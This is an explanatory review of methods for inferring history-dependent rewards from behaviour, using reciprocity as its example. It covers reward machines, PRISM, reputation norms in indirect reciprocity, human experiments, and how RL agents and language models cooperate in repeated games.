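Some methods train a neural network to summarize the past, which avoids having to choose nodes and labels. Researchers developed several of them to study animals that switch between goals. SWIRL, an earlier method, copies recent states into the present one. For a mouse in a labyrinth with 127 locations, remembering two steps requires $127^2=16{,}129$ states, and remembering three requires over two million.

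Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a recurrent network instead, which updates an internal summary after each step. Their method, PRISM, assumes that the agent has a few reward functions and acts on one of them at any moment. From the summary, the network computes a weight $f_k$ for each reward function $k$. After seeing the next action, the observer updates:

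$$P(k\mid a)=\frac{f_k\,\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_k(a\mid s)$ is the probability of the action under reward $k$. Suppose Ana has one reward with a weight of 0.6 on her partner's payoff and another with a weight of 0. After several refusals by Cal, the network gives the first reward a weight of 10%. If she then helps him, the update raises it to 94%, at $\beta=5$. PRISM refits each reward to the moments that seem to belong to it, trains the network to predict those moments from the history, and repeats.

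In one test of PRISM, a simulated agent heads for a goal, and each barrier it hits raises its chance of giving up and heading back by 15 percentage points, up to 90%, much like a person running out of patience. PRISM's estimates of the agent's goal tracked the number of barriers hit, although that number was not in its input. On recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring the labyrinth in the dark, PRISM found rewards for seeking water, going home and exploring. Its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL.

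A recurrent network can summarize histories that would otherwise need a very large machine. But its summary is a list of numbers rather than nodes with a readable meaning, so the observer can't easily check which past events led to the switch.

### Learning from comparisons

An observer could also ask Ana to compare whole histories, including ones that never occurred. Suppose that in one record both players help in the first round and neither helps in the second, while in the other the order is reversed. Each player earns 2 in either record. Without discounting, a Markov reward that ignores the order of events gives both records the same total. Ana's machine gives 3.2 to the first and only 2 to the second, because in the second record the partner's initial refusal has already put them on bad terms by the time they help each other. Under the usual Boltzmann model of comparisons with $\beta=1$,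 she would choose the first record 77% of the time.

Two recent studies learn rewards from comparisons and use a summary of the past, but neither derives that summary from the comparisons. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) starts with a finite-state machine that already describes the task. The machine ranks pairs of trajectories, mainly by how many subgoals the agent completed in the right order, and the learner infers a reward from the rankings. Alinejad and colleagues prove that the resulting behavior is nearly optimal if the rankings are consistent with the true goal, the reward model can express it and the agent explores enough. To use this method for Ana, somebody would first have to know which parts of the past she cares about.

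In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the summary is a belief, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each state the world might be in. The reward for an action is its average over those states. This matches the Ana who has constant values and changing beliefs, since how much she values helping Cal depends on how likely she thinks he is to be cooperative.

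The paper analyzes how small errors in the model used to compute the beliefs carry over into the description of each trajectory and then into the learned reward. In Ana's case the resulting errors could be large. Suppose she thinks that people sometimes change, so after ten refusals and one act of help she gives Cal a 36% chance of being cooperative, and helps him. An observer who assumes she thinks people never change would calculate that she gives him a chance of about one in 400 million. The observer would then believe she is sure Cal is selfish, and could only explain her help by concluding that she values selfish people's welfare.

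### How much of the past is enough

Whether a short summary exists at all depends on the person's preferences. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, works out when two histories can share one. They must meet three conditions:

- The world is in the same state after both.
- The person places the same value on every possible plan for the future after both.
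- If the same thing happens next, the two extended histories still meet these conditions.

Grouping histories in this way gives the smallest summary that still lets us evaluate the person's preferences one step at a time, provided those preferences are continuous and consistent over time and meet some further conditions.

For the tit-for-tat Ana, all histories that end with the partner's help belong together, and so do all that end with a refusal, so she needs exactly two nodes. If she instead forgives a refusal only after the partner helps twice in a row, her weight is 0 both right after a refusal and after a refusal followed by one act of help. One more act of help restores her concern only in the second case, so she needs a third node to separate these histories. An observer who looked only at her next move would group them together.

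Some people's rewards can't be represented exactly with any finite number of nodes. The version of Ana who believed that character never changes had to remember how many more times a partner had helped than refused. After ten rounds with one partner, that difference can take 11 values, compared with 1,024 possible sequences of his moves. The number of possible values keeps growing with each round, so a machine of fixed size can only approximate her rewards, even though she has to remember only one number for each partner.

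Haskell also gives conditions for splitting the summary into two parts, one for what a person needs to remember to predict the future and judge risks, and one for what affects their tastes. For Ana, these are her opinion of Cal and her concern for him. However, Haskell starts from complete preferences, which include comparisons such as whether the same future would be better after a happy past or a traumatic one. Choices can't reveal these comparisons, because nobody chooses their past. The outside world in the model also develops regardless of what the person does, so a partner who reacts to Ana doesn't fit. The theory specifies which distinctions a summary must keep, but not how to find them in a log of behavior.

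### The closest test on people

Nobody seems to have tested a method for learning reward machines on human reciprocity. The reward-machine studies above used simulated tasks, and PRISM's real data came from mice and from robot arms under human control. The closest study of people, *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), analyzed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in repeated public goods games. In these games, players choose how much to put into a common pot, and each contribution benefits everyone but returns less to the contributor than it cost.

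Their model gives each player two reward functions, one cooperative and one defecting, and a fixed probability of switching between them after each round. A player's reward can depend on the average contribution of the others, but the probability of switching can't, so the model can't represent a player who stopped cooperating *because* the others did. In a reward machine, by contrast, the partner's conduct moves a player from one node to another.

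Hausladen and colleagues first grouped the players by the shape of their contributions over time. One group, which they call Switchers, made up 21.4% of participants and changed intention in 39 to 48% of rounds. They interpret this as a distinct way of playing, in which people keep trying out both approaches. But a player who switches in nearly 50% of rounds is very hard to distinguish from one who chooses by coin toss. Switchers also responded less to the others' contributions than other players did, with a correlation of 0.14 against 0.41, so they are not good candidates for reciprocators.

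Two other groups in the ten-round games are more relevant. One started with high contributions and at some point stopped contributing for good, much as Grim would. The other also started high, and its contributions collapsed mostly toward the end. Hausladen and colleagues note that this second pattern fits selfish players who contribute early to keep the others contributing, then stop so they can profit from the others' contributions. Such a player's values don't change during the game, but the model represents both groups as switching from a cooperative reward to a defecting one.

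### How a strategy can pass for a value

A sufficiently flexible history-dependent reward can fit any strategy at all. Let $\pi(a\mid h)$ be the probability that a person takes action $a$ after history $h$, and suppose it is never zero. Define the reward as

$$r(h,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a\mid h)$$

A person who considers each round separately and follows the Boltzmann rule with this reward chooses $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid h)$, exactly as observed. Such a reward can be constructed equally well for someone who is generous, someone who is dishonest and someone who is following instructions, so a good fit is no evidence that the reward describes what the person cares about.

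Limiting the observer to two nodes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ana is selfish and thinks there is a 90% chance of another round. She expects a partner who is new or has just helped to help for as long as she does, and a partner who has just refused to keep refusing whatever she does. With a partner she expects to help, helping from now on is worth $2/(1-0.9)=20$ to her, while refusing brings 3 once and nothing afterward, a difference of 17. With a partner she expects to refuse, helping is worth 1 less than refusing. She therefore plays tit-for-tat with everyone.

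Suppose the reciprocal Ana has a weight of 6 on good terms and 0 on bad terms. Within a single round, helping is then worth $3\times6-1=17$ more than refusing on good terms, and 1 less on bad terms. The two women make every choice, including mistakes, with the same probability, so by Murjani and Patel's argument, ordinary rounds can never change the odds between them. A weight of 6 would look suspicious, since few people care six times as much about an acquaintance as about themselves. But at $\beta=5$ a weight of 1 already makes help almost certain on good terms, so an observer who insisted on a reasonable weight would see almost no difference in behavior.

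Both accounts contain the same two-node memory, which is part of the reward if Ana is reciprocal and part of her beliefs about how her partners will behave if she is selfish. Reward machines put all the dependence on history into the reward. If the observer's description of the world leaves out how Ana expects her partners to react, the observer can only represent her strategy as part of the reward.

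An observer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take a reciprocator for a selfish planner. Topper and colleagues' method computes long-run rewards from transition probabilities that the observer supplies. If the observer supplies the selfish Ana's expectations, a one-node machine whose rewards include no concern for others explains her behavior as well as the two-node machine does. A preference for small machines would then select the one-node machine, even if Ana is a reciprocator who has never thought about the next round.

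Announcing a last round distinguishes the two accounts, as it did in the experiments on repeated games, but only if the observer chooses the labels carefully. If "this is the last round" is one of the events that can move the machine to another node, the algorithm can fit the selfish Ana by learning that her concern for Ben vanishes whenever an ending is announced. PRISM's network could do the same without the label, because it can count rounds. The number of rounds left should therefore affect only the calculation of future rewards, and the labels should record only what partners have done. The same machine, learned from ordinary rounds, must then predict the last round too, and it will wrongly predict that the selfish Ana helps Ben.

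## Reputation and social roles as part of the history

So far, Ana's history with each partner has included only what that partner did to her. With indirect reciprocity, it also includes how that partner treated others. A reward machine can store this record, but Ana still has to judge whether the partner behaved well, and people use different rules to make that judgment. An observer who assumes the wrong rule can mistake a principled refusal for selfishness.

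### Rules for judging a donor

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with a one-sided version of the donation game. A donor either gives up 1 unit of payoff so that a recipient gains 3, or refuses. Other people learn what the donor did, and the donor gets a good or bad reputation that affects who will help the donor later. The rule that assigns this reputation is called a social norm.

The simplest norm is image scoring, under which helping is good and refusing is bad. It uses only first-order information, meaning what the donor did. Other norms also use second-order information, meaning the reputation of the person the donor helped or refused. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes Sugden's "standing" model, in which everybody starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help someone in good standing. *Justified defection is neither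 justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) compares a simple version of standing with image scoring and two stricter norms.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
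| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a free rider gets a bad reputation, and others may then refuse to help that donor. Donors who care about their own prospects therefore do better to help everyone, and free riders prosper. Standing removes this problem by treating the refusal to help a bad recipient, which researchers call "justified defection", as good.

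Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for norms that sustain cooperation despite occasional mistakes. They let the judgment of a donor also depend on the donor's own reputation, so a norm has eight entries (two donor reputations, two recipient reputations and two acts). A strategy adds four more, which specify whether a donor helps or refuses for each combination of reputations. Each entry can take two values, giving $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ candidates. The eight most successful norms became known as the "leading eight". Under all of them, helping a good recipient is good, refusing one is bad, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. Standing and stern judging meet these conditions, while image scoring and shunning fail the last one.

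### Dee, Eve and Ana

Suppose Dee refuses to help Eve, and Ana later refuses to help Dee. A learner that scores each act without its history records only that Ana refused somebody. It compares a selfish Ana, who puts a weight of 0 on other people's payoffs, with a generous Ana, who puts a weight of 0.6 on them. At $\beta = 5$, the selfish Ana refuses 99.3% of the time and the generous Ana 1.8% of the time, so her refusal multiplies the odds that she is selfish by about 55.

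A better-informed learner knows that Eve had a good reputation and that Dee refused her anyway. It also considers a discriminating Ana, who puts a weight of 0.6 on good people's payoffs and 0 on bad people's. Dee has a bad reputation under all four norms, so the discriminating Ana would refuse her with probability 99.3%, the same as the selfish Ana. The refusal is justified and does not help the learner distinguish the two. The learner has to wait until Ana meets someone with a good reputation.

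Now suppose Eve had a bad reputation. Under standing or stern judging, Dee did nothing wrong, so an Ana who uses either norm has refused a good person, but under image scoring or shunning, Dee is bad and the refusal is still justified. A learner that starts out thinking Ana is equally likely to be selfish, to use standing or to use image scoring would, after the refusal, give standing a probability of about 1% and split the rest evenly between selfishness and image scoring.

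Ana and the learner may also have heard different things. Suppose Ana uses standing, and the learner knows that Eve was a free rider but thinks there is only a 50% chance that Ana knew it. If Ana thought Eve was a good person, she also thought Dee had behaved badly. Averaged over both possibilities, a discriminating Ana would refuse with a probability of about 51%, so her refusal only doubles the odds that she is selfish. If Dee did refuse a good person but Ana never heard about it, the learner would err in Ana's favor by treating Dee's behavior as her reason for refusing.

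The four norms differ only in the reputation they give someone who has dealt with a bad recipient. To learn which norm Ana uses, an observer has to see how she treats someone who refused to help a bad recipient and someone who helped one. Her responses to these two people would together identify her norm.

### Whether people check who was refused

Experimental results differ on how much second-order information matters. Tateishi and Imada (2026) review the earlier studies in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*. Milinski and colleagues found in 2001 that showing players second-order information did not change how they treated someone who had refused to help. In a 2009 experiment by Ule and colleagues, players who helped conditionally were about twice as likely to rely on first-order information alone as to use both first- and second-order information.

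Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, found that information about a recipient's reputation had some effect on giving. Their 192 students played 14 rounds and never met the same partner twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity. A donor could keep a sum of money (25 cents in the low-cost treatments, 75 cents in the high-cost ones) or give it up so that the recipient received $1.25. Donors who knew nothing about the recipient gave 75% of the time at the low cost and 19% at the high cost. The table shows how often donors gave when they had second-order information.

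| What the recipient last did as a donor | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to someone who had given | 91% | 66% |
| Gave to someone who had kept the money | 80% | 49% |
| Refused someone who had kept the money | 75% | 32% |
| Refused someone who had given | 50% | 29% |

The paper's text lists two of these figures under the wrong conditions, but its averages match the arrangement here. Donors rewarded justified refusals slightly, but neither difference between the last two rows is statistically significant. The differences between the first two rows are borderline (p = 0.08 and p = 0.06). Second-order information did increase giving overall.

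*Reputation-based cooperation* (Swakman, Molleman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 160 people played 100 rounds in groups of ten. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions. In most groups, they could also look up what the recipient had known about the other person when making one of those decisions. Refusals accounted for 62.5% of these requests when looking was free and 87.5% when it cost a small fee. Donors were much more likely to help someone who had refused a selfish person than someone who had refused a helpful one. This fits standing better than stern judging, which would also require people to check whom a helper had helped.

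Swakman and colleagues also classified the players individually. The most common type used only first-order information, and helped 4% of the recipients who had refused three times and 81% of those who had helped three times. A substantial minority also used second-order information. A few "cautious defectors" responded to their own record and ignored the recipient's. They helped 60% of the time when they had not helped recently, and 15% after helping twice in a row.

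Cautious defectors are the reputational version of the selfish planner. An observer has to record Ana's own reputation as well as her partner's to recognize one. Anonymity also helps, as last rounds do. Bolton and colleagues describe an experiment by Engelmann and Fischbacher in which only half the players could build a reputation at any time. Most of the giving was strategic, but some people rewarded a good record even when doing so would not affect their own reputation.

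People may also respond differently depending on what they learn first. In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) let 152 people uncover a recipient's past acts and the records of those affected in any order. When players first saw that the recipient had refused to help someone, the record of the person refused influenced their decision. But when they first saw that the recipient had dealt with someone who had a bad record, how the recipient had treated that person had no significant effect. Okada and colleagues suggest that people ignore how someone treats a person with a bad record and leave their opinion of that someone unchanged. If so, a learner would need to know the order in which Ana heard the facts.

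Ratings support the idea that people withhold judgment when a donor refuses to help a bad recipient. Yamamoto and colleagues asked three groups of 200 people in Japan to rate a donor in a restaurant, a neighborhood or an economic game on a scale from 3 to 15. The median rating for helping was between 11 and 13, whatever the recipient's reputation, while the median for refusing a good recipient was between 6 and 8. Refusing a bad recipient got a median of 9, the middle of the scale, in all three scenarios. The ratings formed one peak, not the two that would be expected if some participants had used image scoring and others standing. A learner that allows only good and bad reputations can't represent this neutral judgment.

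Tateishi and Imada repeated the economic scenario with 604 people in Japan and a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rated a donor who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than one who refused a bad recipient. They rated a donor who helped a good recipient about 4 points higher than one who helped a bad recipient, and this gap was 6 points larger when both people belonged to the participant's own group. But participants said they would be more willing to donate to a donor who had refused a good recipient than to one who had refused a bad recipient. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this. The choices were hypothetical, so they may not reflect what people would really do, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using people's moral ratings to predict their behavior.

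Members of a community may also follow different norms. In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) show that every stable cooperative outcome in their model contains several strategies that reflect different moral judgments. In their experiment, more than 75% of participants played one of the predicted strategies. A learner should therefore estimate Ana's norm from her own behavior rather than assume she shares her neighbors'.

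### Favors to a group

A favor can also benefit several people at once, some with good reputations and some with bad ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies which norms keep cooperation stable in such cases.

In the main model, three people from a very large population play a public goods game. Each contributes either 1 or nothing to a pot. The pot grows by a factor $R$ between 1 and 3, and the three players split it equally. If $n_C$ players contribute, a contributor ends up with $Rn_C/3 - 1$ and a free rider with $Rn_C/3$.

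A norm now needs 12 entries, because the two co-players can be both good, both bad or one of each, and a strategy needs six. Wei and colleagues checked all $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ pairs of a norm and a strategy. They called a pair stable if a rare newcomer with any other strategy would earn less than the existing population. They assumed three kinds of error, each with a probability of 2%: a player fails to make an intended contribution, an observer wrongly assigns a good reputation, or an observer wrongly assigns a bad one.

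| Growth factor $R$ | Stable pairs that sustain cooperation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 656 |
| 1.5 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 24 |

The 128 pairs that remain at $R = 1.1$ also reach the highest payoffs, more than 90% of what perfect cooperation would bring. They all follow a rule that Wei and colleagues summarize as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Five of the 12 entries in the norm are the same in every pair:

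- Contributing when both co-players are good earns a good reputation, whatever the player's own reputation was (two entries).
- Refusing when both co-players are good earns a bad reputation (two entries).
- A good player who refuses when exactly one co-player is bad keeps a good reputation (one entry).

The other seven entries can take either value, which gives $2^7 = 128$ norms. Each norm has exactly one stable cooperative strategy.

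To deter free riding, good players must refuse to contribute even when only one of their two co-players is bad. Refusing only when both are bad would not deter anyone, because such groups are too rare. If 5% of the population has a bad reputation, a player meets exactly one bad co-player in 9.5% of games and two in 0.25%. A lone free rider would therefore almost always be in a group with two good players, and would profit if they kept contributing.

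The 128 pairs differ in how well they resist people who never contribute. To a close approximation, a pair resists them when

$$R > 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\mu_G + \gamma\,(\mu_e + \mu_B)$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\mu_B$ are the rates of wrongly assigned good and bad reputations, $\mu_e$ is the rate of failed contributions, and $\gamma$ is 2, 4/3, 2/3 or 0, depending on the pair. (This $\gamma$ has nothing to do with discounting.) With all errors at 2%, the threshold is about 1.09 for the weakest pairs and 1.01 for the strongest, which explains why all 128 survive at $R = 1.1$ and only 24 at 1.02.

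The abstract's claim that the rule is necessary and sufficient for cooperation is too strong, since 528 other pairs also sustain some cooperation at $R = 2$. The rule identifies the pairs that still sustain cooperation when contributing is barely worthwhile. In games with four players, 2,048 pairs follow the same rule and again achieve the most cooperation. The experiments above also give reason to doubt the model's assumption that everyone uses the same norm and agrees about everyone's reputation.

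Suppose Ana follows this rule in a group with Ben, who is good, and Cal, who is bad. She refuses to contribute, although this hurts Ben too. At $R = 2$, contributing would cost her a net 1/3 and give each of the others 2/3. If she added up weights of 0.6 for Ben and 0 for Cal, contributing would be worth $0.6 \times \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 \approx 0.07$ to her, and she would do it. A learner that assumes she adds up weights, with Ben's fixed at 0.6, could fit her refusal only with a weight for Cal below −0.1. That weight would imply that she wants Cal to suffer, when she is following a rule about mixed groups.

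The same norm can also produce different behavior in different communities. Under 12 of the 128 pairs, a population can settle into either widespread cooperation or a state where nearly everybody has a bad reputation and refuses to contribute. The outcome depends on whether the initial share of good reputations is above or below a tipping point. These norms make it hard for people with bad reputations to recover, because they rarely meet enough good people to redeem themselves. The problem arises when observers wrongly assign bad reputations much more often than good ones. In the case that Wei and colleagues examined in detail, it did not appear when the ratio of these two errors was 20 or less. Someone who inferred values from how often people help would call one of these communities generous and the other selfish, although their members follow the same rules.

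### How two language models judged the players

Wei and colleagues also asked two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge players in the three-person game. Between September and December 2025, they presented every combination of act and reputations 50 times and asked whether the act was acceptable. They labeled the acts X and Y in the main prompts to keep the words "cooperate" and "defect" from influencing the answers.

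When the prompt contained only the basic facts of the game, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing in almost every situation, much like image scoring. Wei and colleagues then added background to the prompt, either the common features of the leading eight or the aim of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riding. Both additions made the models more willing to approve of refusing bad players, mainly when both co-players were bad. When only one was bad, the models still approved of a good player's refusal in fewer than half of the runs. Wei and colleagues conclude that such models tend to be "overly forgiving" and unreliable at preventing exploitation.

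The models judged free riders leniently but were hard on people who refused to support them. A reward learner that used these judgments to label Ana's behavior would make the same mistake as the learner that scores each act on its own. The standard here is also theoretical. The people in the study by Yamamoto and colleagues did not clearly approve of justified refusals either, so the models may be closer to human judgment than to the norms that work best in the theoretical model. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may judge differently.

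### Whose turn it is

People do not always expect a favor to be returned, even when both people have good reputations. Chen and Saxe (2026), in *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships*, give the example of two colleagues, Igor and Marie, who go out for coffee, and Igor pays. If they are equals, we might expect Marie to pay next time, but if Igor is her boss, we might expect him to pay again. The anthropologist David Graeber had argued that a favor creates a debt between equals but sets a precedent in a hierarchy. Chen and Saxe tested this in six experiments with 599 US adults.

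In the first experiment, participants read about everyday favors and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much the two people would expect each possible next step.

| Description of the relationship | The recipient does the favor next time | The same person does it again |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| Equal power, status or influence | 4.75 | 4.49 |
| Unequal power, status or influence | 3.48 | 5.25 |

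The second experiment specified who ranked higher. Participants expected the same person to repeat the favor whether that person was the superior (4.87) or the subordinate (4.86). The third experiment used familiar relationships, such as cousins or an uncle and nephew, and found a similar but smaller difference.

People could expect a favor to be repeated only because it belongs to a certain role. In many US workplaces, the junior person walks to the senior person's office. So in the fourth experiment, participants predicted who would do a favor before they learned who did. Chen and Saxe estimate that when the two people were equals, participants expected the same person to do the favor again about 20% of the time. In unequal relationships, the figure was 70 to 76% when the first favor matched their prediction and 40 to 45% when it contradicted it. Both customary roles and precedent therefore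 affected their expectations.

The last two experiments were games with real money. Participants imagined visiting an unfamiliar society, where they met simulated partners of higher, lower or equal rank. Each player chose whether to give or receive a favor, and the pair earned points only if one gave and the other received. In the final experiment, receiving earned two points and giving earned one. After a successful first round with a partner of different rank, participants kept the same roles about 76 to 84% of the time, even if that meant giving again for the lower payoff. With a partner of equal rank, they did so about 53 to 56% of the time.

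The effect of hierarchy is much clearer than the expectation of reciprocity between equals. In the games, participants with an equal partner split almost evenly between repeating and switching, and in the first three experiments, reciprocity between equals led by only 0.25 to 0.5 points on the seven-point scale. The experiments covered only people in the United States and only the next interaction, not the long-run balance of favors.

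Saxe told MIT News that keeping track of turns may be extra work people do when they want to keep a relationship equal, whereas following a precedent is easier. Chen and Saxe add that in a hierarchy, repeating the roles may also affirm who ranks above whom.

They point out that most laboratory evidence for reciprocity comes from anonymous strangers, who probably assume they are equals. The weights that Bruhin and colleagues measured in Zurich may therefore not predict well how an employee treats a boss. If Ana's boss buys the coffee ten times in a row and Ana never does, a learner that expects favors to alternate would infer that she cares little about him. But she may be doing what both of them expect.

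### What the learner has to store

When Ana responded only to how partners treated her, the learner could keep a separate node for each partner. It can still do so under image scoring, because Dee's act alone determines her new reputation. It can't when reputations follow standing, because Dee's new reputation depends on Eve's reputation when Dee refused her, Eve's depends on whom she had helped or refused, and so on. The learner can avoid storing this whole chain by updating everyone's reputation after each act, but then it has to track people Ana may never meet.

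In a community of ten people who agree about everybody, the learner needs ten reputations, including Ana's own. If each person instead forms a private opinion of each of the other nine, there are 90 opinions. To interpret Ana's choices, the learner needs only her nine opinions, but it has to infer them from what she has seen and heard.

The learner also has to infer the norm. There are 16 norms that use only the donor's act and the recipient's reputation, and 256 if the donor's own reputation matters too. In groups of three, the number rises to 4,096. Allowing a neutral verdict raises the number of simplest norms from 16 to 81. Many of these would fit Ana's record equally well, since she may rarely meet anyone who has dealt with a bad person.

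Finally, the learner needs to record the relationship between Ana and each partner, because it affects whose turn it is. The relationship can change without anyone doing a favor. If a promotion puts Ana on the same level as her boss and she starts paying for every second coffee, a learner with no record of the promotion would infer that she has grown fonder of him.

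## How AI agents reciprocate when they deal with others

When designers train an agent by reinforcement learning, they choose its reward, so its behavior shows which rewards can lead to reciprocity. But nobody specified how much a language model should value a partner who has just refused to help it, so researchers study these models much as they study people, with repeated games.

### Training agents to reciprocate

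In most environments, helping someone takes a long series of ordinary actions, so tit-for-tat has no single move to copy. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, got around this by estimating how much each of the partner's actions benefits the reciprocating agent. They call this estimate niceness:

$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the future reward that the reciprocating agent can expect when its partner is in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is what it can expect once the partner takes action $a$. A neural network learns both from experience. An agent's total niceness $N$ adds up its actions so far, with older ones discounted by $\gamma$ per step. The reciprocating agent earns its ordinary reward plus a scaled version of

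$$-\,(N_{\text{self}} - N_{\text{partner}})^2$$

The same network rates both agents, so the method works only when they have the same options and payoffs.

This reward penalizes being nicer than the partner as much as being less nice. Suppose Ana has only this reward and considers each round by itself, help counts for 3 more than refusal, and $\gamma = 0.9$. She helps Cal and he refuses, which puts her ahead by 3. By the next round the gap has shrunk to 2.7. If she refuses now, the gap will be 2.7 if he refuses too, or −0.3 if he helps. If she helps, it will be 5.7 if he refuses or 2.7 if he helps. Refusing leaves the smaller gap either way, so she refuses. If he helps, the two are nearly even, and from then on she does whatever she expects him to do.

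Eccles and colleagues tested reciprocating agents in a game called Coins, where two agents collect coins of two colors on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2. A reciprocating agent paired with a selfish one scored more in total than two selfish agents did, and the pair took fewer of each other's coins. The pair did not reach the near-perfect cooperation of an earlier method that switches between ready-made cooperative and selfish policies. Reciprocating agents also improved results in two five-player games. They were designed with an intrinsic motivation to reciprocate, but the selfish agent cooperated with them only as a means to its own reward, and it returned to free riding when it went on training without them.

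Agents can also learn to reciprocate when no part of their reward is specifically for reciprocating. In experiments from 2020, agents played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which each agent's reward included a random share of the other's. The agents saw only noisy readings of these shares, some more reliable than others. They learned to cooperate with each other and to defect more against a partner that always defected. When both agents got the same noisy reading, they learned only to defect. When the readings differed but were equally reliable, the agents learned to cooperate, often even with a partner that had exploited them throughout.

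A plausible explanation is that agents learn from their partner's conduct. An agent that doesn't know whether it and its partner share interests can take the partner's help as a sign that the partner believes they do. If so, these agents' beliefs change while their values stay constant, even though their behavior looks like gratitude.

Designers can also write reciprocity into the reward when they fine-tune a language model, that is, train a finished model further. One such moral reward penalizes defecting on a partner who has just cooperated:

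$$r_{\text{moral}} = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if the agent defects and the partner cooperated last round}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This reward forbids betrayal but gives no reason to refuse a defector. That reason has to come from the agent's own payoff. If Ana cares about her payoff as well, refusing saves her 1, so for any $\xi$ above 1 she copies her partner's last move. (She still needs some other reason to help at a first meeting.)

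A penalty of 1.8 makes returning help worth 0.8 more to her than refusing, exactly as a weight of 0.6 on her partner's payoff did. The two rewards can lead to different choices when the benefit changes. If her help brought her partner only 1 instead of 3, she would refuse under the weight, because $0.6 \times 1 - 1 = -0.4$, but still help under the penalty. Reuben and Suetens found people reciprocating just as often after the price had doubled, which is closer to how someone avoiding a penalty would behave.

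Reciprocity learned by training on games may be narrow. *Pedagogical Games* reports that fine-tuning a model on moral rewards in purely numerical games cut its harmful actions in unrelated environments by up to 35%, but only when the games were repeated public goods games; training on pairwise reciprocity games did not generalize. Training can still work well within pairwise games. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, learned to cooperate with copies of itself and with an agent that always cooperates, and to defect against one that always defects.

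### Language models in repeated games

Most language models have had no such training, or none that their developers have described. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against simple programs and other models. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection gave each 5. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. One program defected in the first round and then cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 defected against it in every round after the first, as a player following Grim would.

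GPT-4's defection may have been strategy rather than resentment, since defecting is the most profitable response to someone who cooperates regardless. When told in advance that its partner would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. When told that other players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating. But a careful planner would also change its play in the last round, or when the chance of another round varied, and GPT-4 did not. A player that never looks ahead treats the last round like any other, so it can pass the last-round test for intrinsic reciprocity without caring about anyone.

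Later models differ greatly in how often they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompts stated how many rounds there would be. The table shows the cooperation rates of some of the models, averaged over their opponents.

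| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In round ten of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Llama 3.3 70B did the reverse of reciprocating, cooperating 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection.

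Affonso calls the Claude models strict reciprocators and the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, because the Gemini 3 models almost never cooperate right after a defection. But tit-for-tat doesn't cooperate then either. It differs from grim in what it does once the partner has returned to cooperating, and these averages don't isolate that case. GPT-4.1, which Affonso counts as a strict reciprocator, cooperated after only 1.5% of defections, less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

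The last column is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games through round nine but in none in round ten, as a selfish planner would. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but says they may simply not reason backward from the end. Their rates of 57% to 59% may also understate how often they cooperate with cooperative partners, since the strongest models played only against fixed programs, some of which always defect.

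de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, kept different kinds of partner apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds with scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection. An extortionate one cooperated just enough to tempt the model into continuing. The models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones.

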